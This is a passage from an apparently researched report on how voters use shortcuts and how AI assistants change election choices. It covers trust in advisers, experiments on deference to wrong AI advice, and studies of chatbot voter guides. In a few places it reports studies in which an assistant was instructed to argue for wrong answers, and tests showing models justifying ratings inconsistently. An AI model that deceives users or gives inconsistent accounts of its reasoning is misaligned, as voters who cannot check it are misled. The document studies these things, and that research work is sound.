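Knowledge can mislead people too. In another mock campaign, Lau and Redlawsk varied the candidate from the party the volunteer had not registered with. Some volunteers saw a typical moderate from that party, while others saw a candidate who was very liberal on some issues, very conservative on others and moderate on the rest. The two candidates' positions averaged out the same.

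When the candidate was typical, about 81% of sophisticated volunteers who relied heavily on the party label voted correctly, compared with about 55% of those who relied on it less. When the candidate was atypical, the figures were 58% for heavy users and 77% for the others. Less sophisticated volunteers showed smaller effects in the opposite direction. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the 178 participants were divided among eight combinations of candidate, sophistication and reliance on party, with about 22 people in each. The reversal was statistically significant.

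The same pattern appears with real senators. Dancey and Sheagley (2013), in *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, used a large national survey from 2006 to compare people's beliefs about their senators' positions on seven prominent votes with the senators' actual votes. People interested in politics were the most likely to know a senator's position when she had voted with her party, but also the most likely to get it wrong when she had voted against the party. People with less interest more often had no firm belief about her position.

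If a senator votes with her party on five of the seven bills, a voter who always assumes party loyalty will be right about five and confidently wrong about two. A coin toss would get three and a half right on average, so the assumption is worth making. But both errors are on the votes that distinguish this senator from the rest of her party, and those votes may be why the voter is asking about her.

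To some extent, people protect themselves by trusting the party label less when a senator has a reputation for independence. In research across all 50 states, summarized by the political science teaching site PoliSciData, constituents relied on party more when judging loyal senators than less loyal ones. But distrusting the label doesn't tell them how the senator voted. *Inferences Made Easy*, a follow-up to the 2006 study, found that when senators repeatedly broke with their party, constituents knew much less about their votes and were more likely to hold false beliefs about them. These constituents' opinions of their senators also had less to do with whether they agreed with them on policy.

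Such mistakes matter because people judge politicians partly on how they think those politicians voted. In *Congressional Representation*, Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki compared constituents' perceptions with House members' actual votes on 44 bills between 2006 and 2018, and found that people gave better ratings to representatives they believed had voted their way. If voters wrongly assume that a moderate Democrat voted with her party on a bill, she may therefore lose credit with those who would have approved of her actual vote.

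### Ballots without party labels

In many American city and school board elections, the ballot lists no parties, and in a party primary, every candidate belongs to the same party. Voters in these races rely on whatever else they can see or remember, including the order of the names on the ballot.

Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick measured the effect of ballot order in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (1998), using data from Ohio, which rotates names from precinct to precinct. Name order made a detectable difference in 48% of 118 races in 1992, nearly always favoring the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The advantage was larger when the ballot gave no party, when the race had received little publicity and when no incumbent was running. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai found that in California, which chooses its ballot order by lottery, being listed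 first helped candidates in primaries and nonpartisan races but made no clear difference to major-party candidates in general elections. They estimated that it might have changed the winner in roughly 9% of the primaries they examined.

Incumbency is a more reasonable substitute, since a sitting official at least has a record. In *Teams Without Uniforms* (2001), Brian Schaffner, Matthew Streb and Gerald Wright compared partisan and nonpartisan elections and found that voters relied on incumbency much more when the ballot omitted party labels. Voters may also rely on it more when the labels are present but mean nothing to them. In *Do you see what i see?*, Goodman and Murray studied the many Americans who see little or no important difference between the major parties. They expected these voters to lean toward the incumbent, because backing the familiar candidate reduces the risk of regretting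 the choice.

People also judge by appearance. In a study published in 2005, Alexander Todorov and colleagues showed volunteers photographs of the two main candidates in Senate races and asked which looked more competent. When the volunteers recognized neither candidate, the one they chose had won about 70% of the time. Appearance may not have decided those races, since stronger candidates may also have better photographs. But a voter who knows nothing else about a candidate can easily mistake this impression for information.

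When voters know only the candidates' names, they also guess from race and gender. In experiments with such ballots, they penalized candidates of color and favored women. Adding the candidates' occupations almost eliminated both effects, even among highly prejudiced voters. This is one of the more encouraging results for designers, because an assistant can easily look up an occupation and report it briefly.

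Ballot measures have no candidates to judge, and many voters seem to treat "no" as the safe answer. On Proposition 7, 35.7% of those who favored renewable energy voted against the measure, while 12.5% of those who didn't favor it voted for it. Caution probably explains only part of this difference, since some supporters of renewable energy may have had good reasons to reject this particular measure. About one respondent in eight hadn't voted on it. Without an assistant's answer, people who ask about an obscure measure would often vote no by reflex or leave it blank.

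### Whether the mistakes cancel out

Uninformed voters could make many mistakes without changing an election's result. If 10 voters in 100 choose wrongly, five for each candidate, the totals stay the same. If seven wrongly vote for the incumbent and three for the challenger, the incumbent gains four votes, the challenger loses four, and the margin moves by eight.

Larry Bartels, a political scientist, estimated both effects in *Uninformed votes* (1996), using surveys of the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Interviewers had rated how much each respondent knew about politics. Bartels used the votes of well-informed respondents to estimate how less-informed people who were similar in age, income, religion, region and other ways would have voted with full information. If, say, well-informed Catholic union members in the Midwest vote Democratic 70% of the time and poorly informed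 ones 55%, his method attributes the 15-point difference to information.

On average, a person's chance of voting for a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what it was estimated to be if that person were fully informed. Many of these differences canceled out across the electorate, but not all. Incumbent presidents did about 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats did nearly 2 points better. In a two-candidate race, a 5-point gain in one candidate's share moves the margin by 10 points, enough to reverse many presidential elections.

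Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, describes actual votes as about halfway between fully informed choices and coin tosses. Lau and Redlawsk's figure of 75% correct votes is also halfway between the two, although they based it on each voter's own views rather than on the behavior of similar people.

One weakness of Bartels's method is that people who follow politics closely also differ from others in their values and personalities, so giving a less-informed person more facts might not make her vote like them. Models of this kind can also find effects where there should be none. In surveys from 1992 to 2008, the number of adults in the respondent's household, used in place of political knowledge, still improved the model significantly in three of five elections.

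The two lines of research differ on which party benefits from voters' mistakes. Bartels estimated that Democrats would have received fewer votes if voters had been better informed, while Lau and colleagues calculated that the party would have received more if everyone had voted correctly. The periods they studied overlap only partly, but their methods probably explain much of the difference. Designers can conclude that voters' errors don't reliably cancel out, but they should be very cautious about any claim that informing voters favors one side.

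### The dispute over low-information rationality

The optimistic account draws heavily on Samuel Popkin's *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), which argues that people pick up a good deal of political information in daily life without looking for it. They notice prices at the supermarket, hear about layoffs and watch how candidates behave, and they draw sensible conclusions. Popkin called this low-information rationality. His best-known example is President Gerald Ford, who tried to eat a tamale in Texas in 1976 without removing the corn husk. Popkin thought Mexican American voters could reasonably take this as a sign that Ford didn't know their culture and might not understand their concerns.

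Bartels objects that nobody checked whether the sign was accurate. Ford's mistake with a tamale shows very little about whether he or Ronald Reagan, his opponent in the Republican primary, would have served Mexican Americans better. In *The Irrational Electorate*, published in the Wilson Quarterly, Bartels adds that researchers have no objective standard for telling reliable cues from unreliable ones, so he and others compared uninformed voters with informed ones instead.

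James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk raised a broader objection in 2000. They pointed out that psychologists had studied mental shortcuts largely as a source of error, but political scientists had borrowed the idea as a reason for confidence in voters. A party label or an endorsement helps only people with enough background knowledge to interpret it, and people without that knowledge often don't realize they lack it. Lau and Redlawsk's results for novices fit this objection well.

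In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Bartels went further, arguing that most people vote out of loyalty to social groups and parties and adopt policy views to match. They also argued that voters who judge governments on performance often reward or punish them for recent events outside the government's control. If Achen and Bartels are right, more information will help less than either Popkin or his earlier critics hoped, because many votes aren't based on a judgment that better facts could correct.

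Defenders of shortcuts can reply that the critics hold voters to a standard nobody meets. A citizen can't study every office on the ballot, so a cue only has to improve on what she would do without it. By that standard, party labels work well in general elections between typical candidates, and the insurance initiatives show that other cues can work when there are no party labels. The critics have better evidence on primaries, obscure races and voters who know little about politics. Many people want an assistant's help in these cases, so a designer can't assume that users' own shortcuts already work or that repeating the same cues to them will be enough.

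### When a cue misleads, and how an assistant could tell

An assistant rarely knows which shortcut a user would have taken, but it can usually find some evidence in the ballot and the conversation. It can look for four conditions under which a shortcut is likely to mislead.

- The candidate is atypical of the party. Dancey and Sheagley's attentive citizens went wrong here by assuming that their senators had voted the party line. An assistant can compare the candidate's votes on the issues the user has raised with the votes of most of the party. An overall loyalty score is not enough, because a senator who sides with her party 95% of the time may break with it on the one subject the user cares about. If the assistant finds a break, it should name the vote. Policy details weaken the influence of party cues, while prompting people to think harder does not.

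- The party label is missing, or all the candidates share it. Name order mattered more in Ohio's races without labels. An assistant can recognize this condition from a photograph of the ballot or the election office's description of the race. The user's wording may also show what she is using instead, as when she says that she recognizes only one name or that one candidate "looks the part". If the candidates' records are thin, their occupations and previous offices are still worth reporting.

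- The user is wrong about what the cue means. Dancey and Sheagley (2018), in *Partisanship and Perceptions of Party-Line Voting in Congress*, found that people underestimated how often legislators from their own party voted the party line, even after reading that such voting was common. They were fairly accurate about the other party. A user may therefore describe her own party's candidate as independent when he almost never is. An assistant can notice the problem when she gives a reason that the record contradicts. For an endorsement, it can look up who funds the group, which would have exposed the insurers behind some of the consumer-friendly names of 1988. If she gives no reason, it can ask what she takes the label or endorsement to tell her.

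- The reputation is out of date. James Adams, Lawrence Ezrow and Zeynep Somer-Topcu examined election surveys from several European countries in *Is Anybody Listening?* (2011). When parties changed the policies in their election programs, voters did not systematically change their view of where the parties stood. An assistant can check the date of whatever the user relies on and compare it with the party's current program or the candidate's votes since the last election. A user who supports a senator because of a trade vote 15 years ago may still be right about him, but the assistant should check how he has voted on trade since.

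## What changes when an assistant replaces the shortcut

An assistant can warn a user that a cue is likely to mislead her, but then she has to trust the assistant instead. A voter faces the same problem with any adviser whose claims she won't check, and the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins studied it long before chatbots existed.

### When a voter can trust advice

Lupia's (2004) slides on *The Democratic Dilemma*, his 1998 book with McCubbins, describe a voter with two options and a speaker who tells her which is better, though he may not know and may lie. If nothing else keeps him honest, he can persuade her only if she believes that he might know something useful and that he probably wants the same result as she does. Their interests need to match only on this choice, as when two neighbors who dislike each other both want a flood wall built.

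Suppose each option is equally likely to be the better one for her, and a speaker with opposed interests always lies if he knows the answer. Let *k* be the chance that the speaker knows the answer and *c* the chance that he shares her interests. If an ignorant speaker is right half the time, following the advice gives her the better option with probability

½ + *k* × (*c* − ½)

With *k* and *c* both at 0.9, she chooses correctly 86% of the time. If *c* falls to 0.5, the speaker's knowledge doesn't help her. If *c* falls to 0.4, she chooses correctly only 41% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

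Outside forces can give people reason to trust a speaker whose interests are in doubt. He may face a penalty for lying, somebody may verify his claim, or he may have to go to some trouble to speak, which shows that the outcome matters to him. A review of *The Democratic Dilemma* gives the example of jurors, who can believe a witness they have never met because lawyers will cross-examine her and she can be prosecuted for perjury. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, verification replaces the speaker's claim with the truth. If that happens half the time, advice that was right 41% of the time becomes right about 70% of the time.

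Whether a speaker persuades a voter depends on what she believes about him, and those beliefs must be correct for her to choose well. If she mistakes an opponent for an ally, she will follow him and choose badly.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, with advice from another participant. Hidden die rolls decided whether the adviser knew the result and whether he earned money when they were right or when they were wrong. They also ran a survey experiment with 1,464 people, some of whom heard that a talk show host, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on prisons. Lupia concluded that a host's influence depended on how much people thought he knew and how often they thought they agreed with him, and that sharing his ideology mattered only through those two beliefs.

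### Five advisers compared

The same conditions apply to the advisers a voter might use today.

| Adviser | Knowledge | Interests | Penalty for misleading | Chance of a check | Visible effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party label | Good on typical candidates, poor on atypical ones | Known from years of public positions | Lost votes later | High, since opponents and reporters watch | A campaign |
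| Union endorsement | Good on pay and jobs, thinner elsewhere | Plain to most voters | Lost standing with members | Fairly high, because it is public | Money and volunteers |
| Well-informed friend | Varies, but the voter can often judge it | Known from long acquaintance | An awkward conversation, or worse | Moderate | An evening of his time |
| VAA | Good on the issues in its questionnaire | Matter less, because the rule is public | Public criticism | High, since anyone can rerun it | Not needed |
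| Assistant | Broad, but thin on small races | Hard to see | Bad publicity, if somebody notices | Low for any one answer | Almost none |

A voter can use a party label or an endorsement even when she dislikes its source. For example, a restaurant owner who expects a union's candidate to raise her wage bill can treat the union's endorsement as a reason to vote for someone else. She only needs to know what the union wants. She can't use an assistant's advice this way because she doesn't know which outcome, if any, its training favors.

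Sources with known interests are especially informative when they argue against their usual side. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) gives the example of a conservative policy institute that argues for a carbon tax. Its reasoning may be the same as an environmental group's, but the institute risks annoying its supporters, so a reader who can't check the argument may reasonably give the institute's version more weight. An assistant's recommendation can't carry this extra weight, because the assistant has no usual side.

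Of the shortcuts, asking a friend is the most like asking an assistant. NPR noted that Adam Johnson went through his ballot with ChatGPT when he might otherwise have talked to a friend or relative. A friend and an assistant can both explain their advice and fit it to the person asking. But Johnson would know what a friend does for a living and whether that friend follows local politics, and the friend would have to face him after the election.

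People may nevertheless defer to an assistant more readily than to another person. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which students answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser and then answered again. In one experiment, students accepted a language model's answer 83% of the time and another participant's 65% of the time. The result is weak evidence about deference to friends, because the human advisers were fellow participants, and the questions were not political.

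A voting advice application covers less than an assistant, but its information is often more reliable. Parties supply their own answers to Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, and Atkinson and Saproza cite earlier research in which language models did poorly at reproducing those answers. They add that a model may miss promises made during the campaign unless it searches the web.

### What the user cannot see

An AI company has reason to want its political answers to be accurate, since a scandal would drive customers away. It also has reason to want users to enjoy the conversation, and the two aims can conflict. Rafael Batista, the Johns Hopkins researcher, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources, which makes bias hard to identify. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral, but a user cannot confirm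 that from the answer she receives.

Even people who know that an assistant is unreliable may not know why. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed one version of the assistant to argue for wrong answers, and showed participants the correct answer after each conversation. Participants noticed that this version was often wrong, but on seven-point scales they rated honest error (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) about equally likely. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, they couldn't tell a low *k* from a low *c*. The distinction should affect how they respond, because an adviser who is ignorant about one subject may still be excellent on another, while a deceptive adviser deserves no trust on any subject.

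An assistant may also rely on sources without the user knowing. Loi had AI systems rate the strength of short policy arguments attributed to different organizations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy 0.36 out of 1 when he attributed it to CODEPINK, an antiwar group, and 0.64 when he attributed the same words to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the scores were almost identical, at 0.74 and 0.72. Loi thinks attention to the source is sometimes right, as in the carbon tax example, but he objects that the systems have no stated rule for it. In his earlier tests of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, one model justified its ratings in one conversation by saying that only the reasoning should count, and in another by stressing the source's importance.

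The advice is also private. When a union endorses a candidate, her rival can dispute its reasons in public. If an assistant misstates the rival's record in a chat, he won't know to object. Tailoring makes such mistakes harder to spot, because two neighbors who get different recommendations can't easily tell whether the assistant responded to their different values or made a mistake with one of them.

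Finally, an assistant has little political record to judge it by. A reader can look up whom a newspaper endorsed 20 years ago and how those politicians turned out. Few people publish what a chatbot told them, and the chatbots keep changing. ChatGPT had once refused to discuss politics with Johnson, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, the model that Jones and colleagues used in their first experiment. The length of an answer is also less informative. A friend who writes three pages about the school board election has at least shown that he cares who wins, but an assistant can produce a long, careful-looking answer in seconds, so users can't infer much from it.

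### A finished answer instead of a signal

A voter who relies on a party label still has to decide how well it fits the candidate and how much it should count. An assistant can make both decisions for her and give her a conclusion with an argument for it.

In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues tested how much argument adds to a bare recommendation. They picked questions that participants had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average), and had an AI assistant recommend the wrong answer. Some participants saw only one line naming that answer, which is roughly what an endorsement provides. Others could discuss it with the assistant for up to five minutes. The wrong answer was accepted by 17% of those who saw the single line and 42% of those who could have the conversation. Ordinary assistants aren't told to be as persuasive as possible, as this one was, but one that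 is mistaken about a candidate would presumably still defend its false claim well.

A finished answer also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people who couldn't consult the model declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could. In a repeat that used prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

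A later experiment also measured confidence and accuracy. Without money at stake, average confidence rose from about 30 points out of 100 without the model to 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The drop in accuracy reflects how the researchers chose the questions, and a better model would have raised the score. The greater worry for elections is that people become less willing to say "I don't know." Some people who know nothing about a judicial race leave it blank, which lets better-informed voters decide. If an assistant supplies a name, they will probably vote. Their votes help if the assistant has found something relevant about the candidates, and otherwise add noise or bias.

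### What an assistant adds

Unlike a cue such as an endorsement printed on a flyer, an assistant can explain why it thinks a candidate fits, and a user who disagrees with the reason can reject the recommendation. This advantage depends on people noticing bad reasons. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of helping people judge facts that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Users were given the full text, the relevant passages or an explanation written by a language model. The explanations led to quick decisions, but they also led people to trust the tool too much and miss more of its errors. Preliminary evidence suggested that the problem was worse for complex answers. A short quotation from a voting record is therefore likely to protect a user better than a fluent paragraph about what the vote meant.

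Users can also ask an assistant follow-up questions. A voter who sees a union's name on a flyer can't learn from it whether the union objected to the candidate's view on pensions or only preferred her opponent. Atkinson and Saproza point out that conversation also lets the user decide which issues matter, whereas a VAA's designers must choose its questions in advance. They expect assistants to reach people whom VAAs miss. VAA users tend to be young, well educated and interested in politics, and so need the least help, while assistants are built into search engines and messaging apps that people already use.

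The case for assistants is strongest where voters have almost no other information. Several voters told NPR they used chatbots for down-ballot races with little news coverage. Suppose an assistant has only a 30% chance of finding useful information about two candidates for the water board and, if it finds any, a 90% chance of using it in the voter's interest. By the formula above, its advice is right 62% of the time, which is unimpressive but better than choosing the first name on the ballot, which would be right about half the time.

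Thin coverage limits the assistant as well as the voter. An assistant that found nothing can still write a confident comparison, and the voter may not be able to tell it from one based on a voting record. The assistant can also tell her that it found nothing, which would let her rely on a friend instead or leave the race blank.

### Whether people check

Most people who see an AI answer in a search engine don't open its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages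 without one.

The summaries may not have caused the difference between 8% and 15%. Google showed them for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "what", compared with 18% of all searches, and people can often stop once they have a short answer to such a question. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which gives the same click figures, warns that the data can't show cause and effect. Hardly anyone used a summary's links to check it, and that 1% figure doesn't depend on the comparison. The searches covered every subject, though, and some voters may take more care when deciding how to vote.

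Many people do check under better conditions. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a web search button. Half the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages people opened. Of the participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People's general trust in chatbots strongly predicted whether they checked, but whether the chatbot was right on a given question made no detectable difference. Only 1% of the ordinary pages people visited came from links in the chatbot's answers.

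Checking the chatbot's answers helped participants little. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make them more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results were misleading. Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy overall but had no clear benefit when the first chatbot was wrong. Participants were also somewhat more likely to accept wrong answers from a chatbot with a warm, friendly style. Citations can therefore correct an assistant's mistakes only if users open them and the cited pages settle the question.

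Other experiments have measured how often people follow wrong advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Shaw and Nave, who let people consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems and secretly varied whether its advice was correct. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, wrong advice made people less accurate than having no assistant, yet consulting the assistant raised their confidence. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they could evidently tell the two apart a little.

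Money and quick feedback reduced people's reliance on AI advice, but voters get neither. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants received a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that they rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the rest. Marcoccia and colleagues offered 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. In one experiment, this cut requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of a possible six and raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. Even ten cents is about a hundred times what an hour of checking was worth to the voter in the earlier statewide race example.

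Feedback seems to matter even more than money. When participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment learned the correct answer each time, an assistant that had been right on four questions in a row persuaded 95% of them on the fifth, and one that had been wrong on all four persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. The researchers name politics among the subjects where decisive feedback may never come.

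Knowing something about the subject gave participants some protection against false claims. On the first question of the first two experiments, where participants tended to be very sure of their answers, an assistant that disagreed with them changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. When participants were unsure, as low-information voters mostly are, true and false claims persuaded them about equally.

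Answers that look finished may also discourage questions. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* found that when Claude produced a document, a program or another finished product, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask about Claude's reasoning. The index covered nearly 10,000 conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*. The differences are small, and users may have checked facts outside the chat. But a neat table of picks for a whole ballot is also a finished product, and a designer should expect users to question it less than they would a rough list.

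### How one assistant's mistakes add up

If 100,000 people take bad advice from 100,000 different friends, many of the errors will cancel out. The errors may not cancel out if they all use the same assistant, because it can make a mistake in the same direction for many users (a common error).

Suppose 1,000,000 people vote in a two-candidate race, 100,000 of them follow one assistant, and it misdirects 5% of those followers, or 5,000 people. Each misdirected vote moves the margin by two votes. If all the errors favor the same candidate, the margin moves by 10,000 votes, or one percentage point. If each error is equally likely to favor either candidate, the margin typically moves by 2 × √5,000, or about 140 votes.

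Even a slight lean matters. If 60% of the errors favor one candidate and 40% the other, the margin moves by 2,000 votes on average. A split of 51 to 49 moves it by 200, which is still more than random errors typically do. The difference between one-sided and random errors grows as more people use the assistant. With ten times as many followers, errors that all favor one side move the margin by 100,000 votes, while random errors typically move it by only about 450.

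These numbers assume more reliance than surveys now show. Pew's October survey implies that about 3% of American adults had asked chatbots for suggestions about how to choose a candidate. If 3% of the voters in this example followed a single assistant with the same error rate, the margin would move by at most 3,000 votes, which would still be enough to decide a very close race. Real errors also do not seem to be random, since Atkinson and Saproza found that Gemini recommended some German parties much more often than a standard matching formula did.

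An assistant can reduce the number of bad votes and still distort the result more. Suppose that, without it, 20,000 of its 100,000 followers would have voted wrongly, 12,000 of them for the incumbent and 8,000 for the challenger. Each wrong vote moves the margin by two, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it, so these mistakes would have moved the margin by 8,000. The assistant cuts the number of mistakes to 5,000, but if all of them favor one candidate, they move the margin by 10,000. An evaluator therefore needs to count the errors favoring each candidate, as well as how many users vote correctly.

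Using several assistants reduces the risk only if they make different mistakes. If ten assistants have 10,000 followers each, and each one's errors all favor a candidate picked independently at random, the typical net shift falls from 10,000 votes to about 3,200. If all ten rely on the same outdated web page, it stays at 10,000. Older shortcuts have the same problem. Voters who pick the first name on the same ballot all make the same mistake, as do voters who assume that an atypical senator votes with her party.

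A false claim that an assistant repeats to everybody doesn't always move votes in one direction. If the assistant wrongly reports that a candidate supports rent control, some tenants will switch to her and some landlords will abandon her, so the totals may change very little even though many people were misled into changing their votes. Leaving her out of a list of candidates is worse in this respect, because she loses votes from everyone who would have chosen her and gains none.

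Shared errors are at least easier to find and correct than scattered ones. An outside tester who puts the same question to an assistant a thousand times has a good chance of finding a mistake that leans one way, and the company can then correct it for every user at once, whereas nobody can test and correct 100,000 friends.

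## Summarizing candidates, parties and ballot measures

A user who asks about the candidates or what a ballot measure would do usually gets a summary and then chooses for herself. If she won't check the summary, she still depends on the assistant's decisions about what to include, even though summarizing looks like the safest reply because the assistant names no winner. Experiments show that people learn from such summaries, but provide much less evidence about whether people then vote better.

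### What people learn from informational chatbots

Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, worked with Donald Green and Yamil Velez of Columbia on a conversational VAA. Before answering, it searches party platforms, speeches and voter guides for relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35 took part in three experiments, the largest with 2,000 people close to the 2024 election. Macdonald (2026), writing for the university, reports that participants' knowledge of where the parties stood improved by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and by about 4 points on others, while their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed.

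Thirteen points is a large gain from a chatbot conversation, but what users learned depended on their priorities. Someone who mentions only rent will learn where the parties stand on rent, but may never hear about a disagreement that matters more to her.

Sevi suggests that polarization may have put these voters off both parties. Lenz offers another explanation, having found that people who learn a candidate's position more often adopt it than switch candidates. An early version of the paper, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), also found weaker effects on votes and party evaluations than on knowledge.

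*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested summaries of ballot measures with 1,463 Californians in October 2024. Participants received either the state's official voter guide on screen or a chatbot that searched the same guide. Each answered five multiple-choice questions about one measure, which concerned the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. They earned 20 cents per correct answer.

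People reading the guide got 75.7% of questions right when the answers lay deep in it, and chatbot users did 13.7 percentage points better. The chatbot made no difference on questions answered in the guide's first page or two. Chatbot users also gave about 55% fewer wrong answers of which they were highly certain. Wrong answers of all kinds fell by almost exactly as much, so the chatbot probably prevented errors without making people better at noticing the ones that remained.

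Part of the gain came from easier searching. In more than a third of the 6,805 exchanges, participants pasted a survey question into the chatbot. A week later, 1,169 participants took a similar quiz without either source, and the two groups scored the same. The lack of a lasting difference may matter less than it seems, because a voter who fills in a mail ballot with the chatbot open doesn't have to remember anything.

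The researchers found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. Chatbot users were 1.0 percentage point more likely to vote yes on the minimum wage, 8.6 points more likely on rent control and 9.0 points more likely on criminal penalties. With only 218 to 262 voters per measure, chance could easily explain each difference. Pooling the three gives a shift of about 6 points toward yes, with a margin of error of about 7. The experiment can't rule out an effect large enough to matter in a close contest, such as the minimum wage measure, which lost that November by 51% to 49%.

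Even a precise average effect of zero wouldn't show that the chatbot changed no votes, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Those switches might take people closer to what they want or further away. To find out which, researchers would need to know each voter's values as well as her vote.

A third experiment came closer to doing this. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a chatbot that answered from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. The researchers tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign and compared it with whatever source of election information people preferred, which is a good stand-in for the baseline shortcut. Chatbot users reported a closer match between their policy preferences and the candidates they chose than people using their preferred source did, although the lab's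 summary doesn't give the size of the difference. Chatbot users were also more inclined to vote and, according to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), felt more positively about the other party's supporters.

The closer match is encouraging, but it measures congruence, not correct voting, and some users may have achieved it by adopting their candidate's views.

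*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,147 people in Britain each researched two political topics. About half used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and the rest used a search engine. On a seven-point scale, agreement with true statements rose by about 0.1 in both groups, and agreement with false ones fell by 0.1 to 0.2. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and search engine users took about 20. Both kinds of research also moved people's opinions slightly in a progressive direction, but the experiment did not measure votes.

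The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The researchers decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but their estimate of the difference between chatbots and search ranged from −0.09 to 0.13. The average gain from research was 0.26 on the same scale, so chatbots could be moderately better or worse than search. The experiment still makes a large difference unlikely, at least on immigration, climate, criminal justice and COVID-19, all subjects with plenty of published material.

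None of these studies measured correct voting in Lau and Redlawsk's sense. A future experiment could do so by giving participants a second look at the choices, as the mock campaigns did. The developers of the voting tool *CivicChats* acknowledge that good chatbot behavior may not lead to better outcomes for voters, and they are running a study that compares three versions of their chatbot with other sources.

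### Whether the conversation itself helps

A chatbot costs more to run and is harder to check than a written page, so it matters whether conversation adds anything. Kamoen and Liebrecht (2022), in *I Need a CAVAA*, added a chatbot to a Dutch-style voting advice application and tested it with 229 people. Participants who could ask the chatbot about the issues answered more factual questions correctly than those who used the plain questionnaire. But the plain questionnaire also lacked the chatbot's explanations, so the improvement may have come from the explanations rather than the conversation. *In pursuit of informed voters* (2026) compared a chatbot to explanations that users could click on. Its 159 participants rated the two about equally and requested information more often when they could click.

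In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, by Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), written text also reduced belief in election rumors. The experiment gave 5,432 registered voters AI-written material as either an article or a chat. The articles worked about as well as the chats, but only a tenth of participants were assigned an article, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

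Users often like the conversation, but that isn't evidence that they learn more from it. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025), 331 Germans discussed the 2024 European election with a GPT-4o chatbot that had no separate collection of party documents to draw on. They found it informative, and those with less education were more likely to feel informed. The study had no control group and didn't test whether participants had learned anything true. Many distrusted the chatbot because it didn't disclose its sources. Since 88% had already used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, they weren't typical low-information voters.

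Designers may therefore be able to meet most of voters' needs with a well-made page and a search box. Conversation probably helps most when a user doesn't understand a term or wants to know how a measure affects her own situation. Conversing with BallotBot also led people to spend about 20 seconds longer researching a question of their own, although they were no more likely to report finding the answer.

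### Fewer false statements, many omissions

The chatbots in the American experiments searched sources that researchers had chosen for them. Voters usually ask general assistants that search the open web, and the accuracy of those assistants' answers has changed quickly. In 2024, experts rated chatbots' election answers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* and judged about half inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 told one tester that Californians could vote by text message. By early 2026, States United found no verifiable factual errors in its sample.

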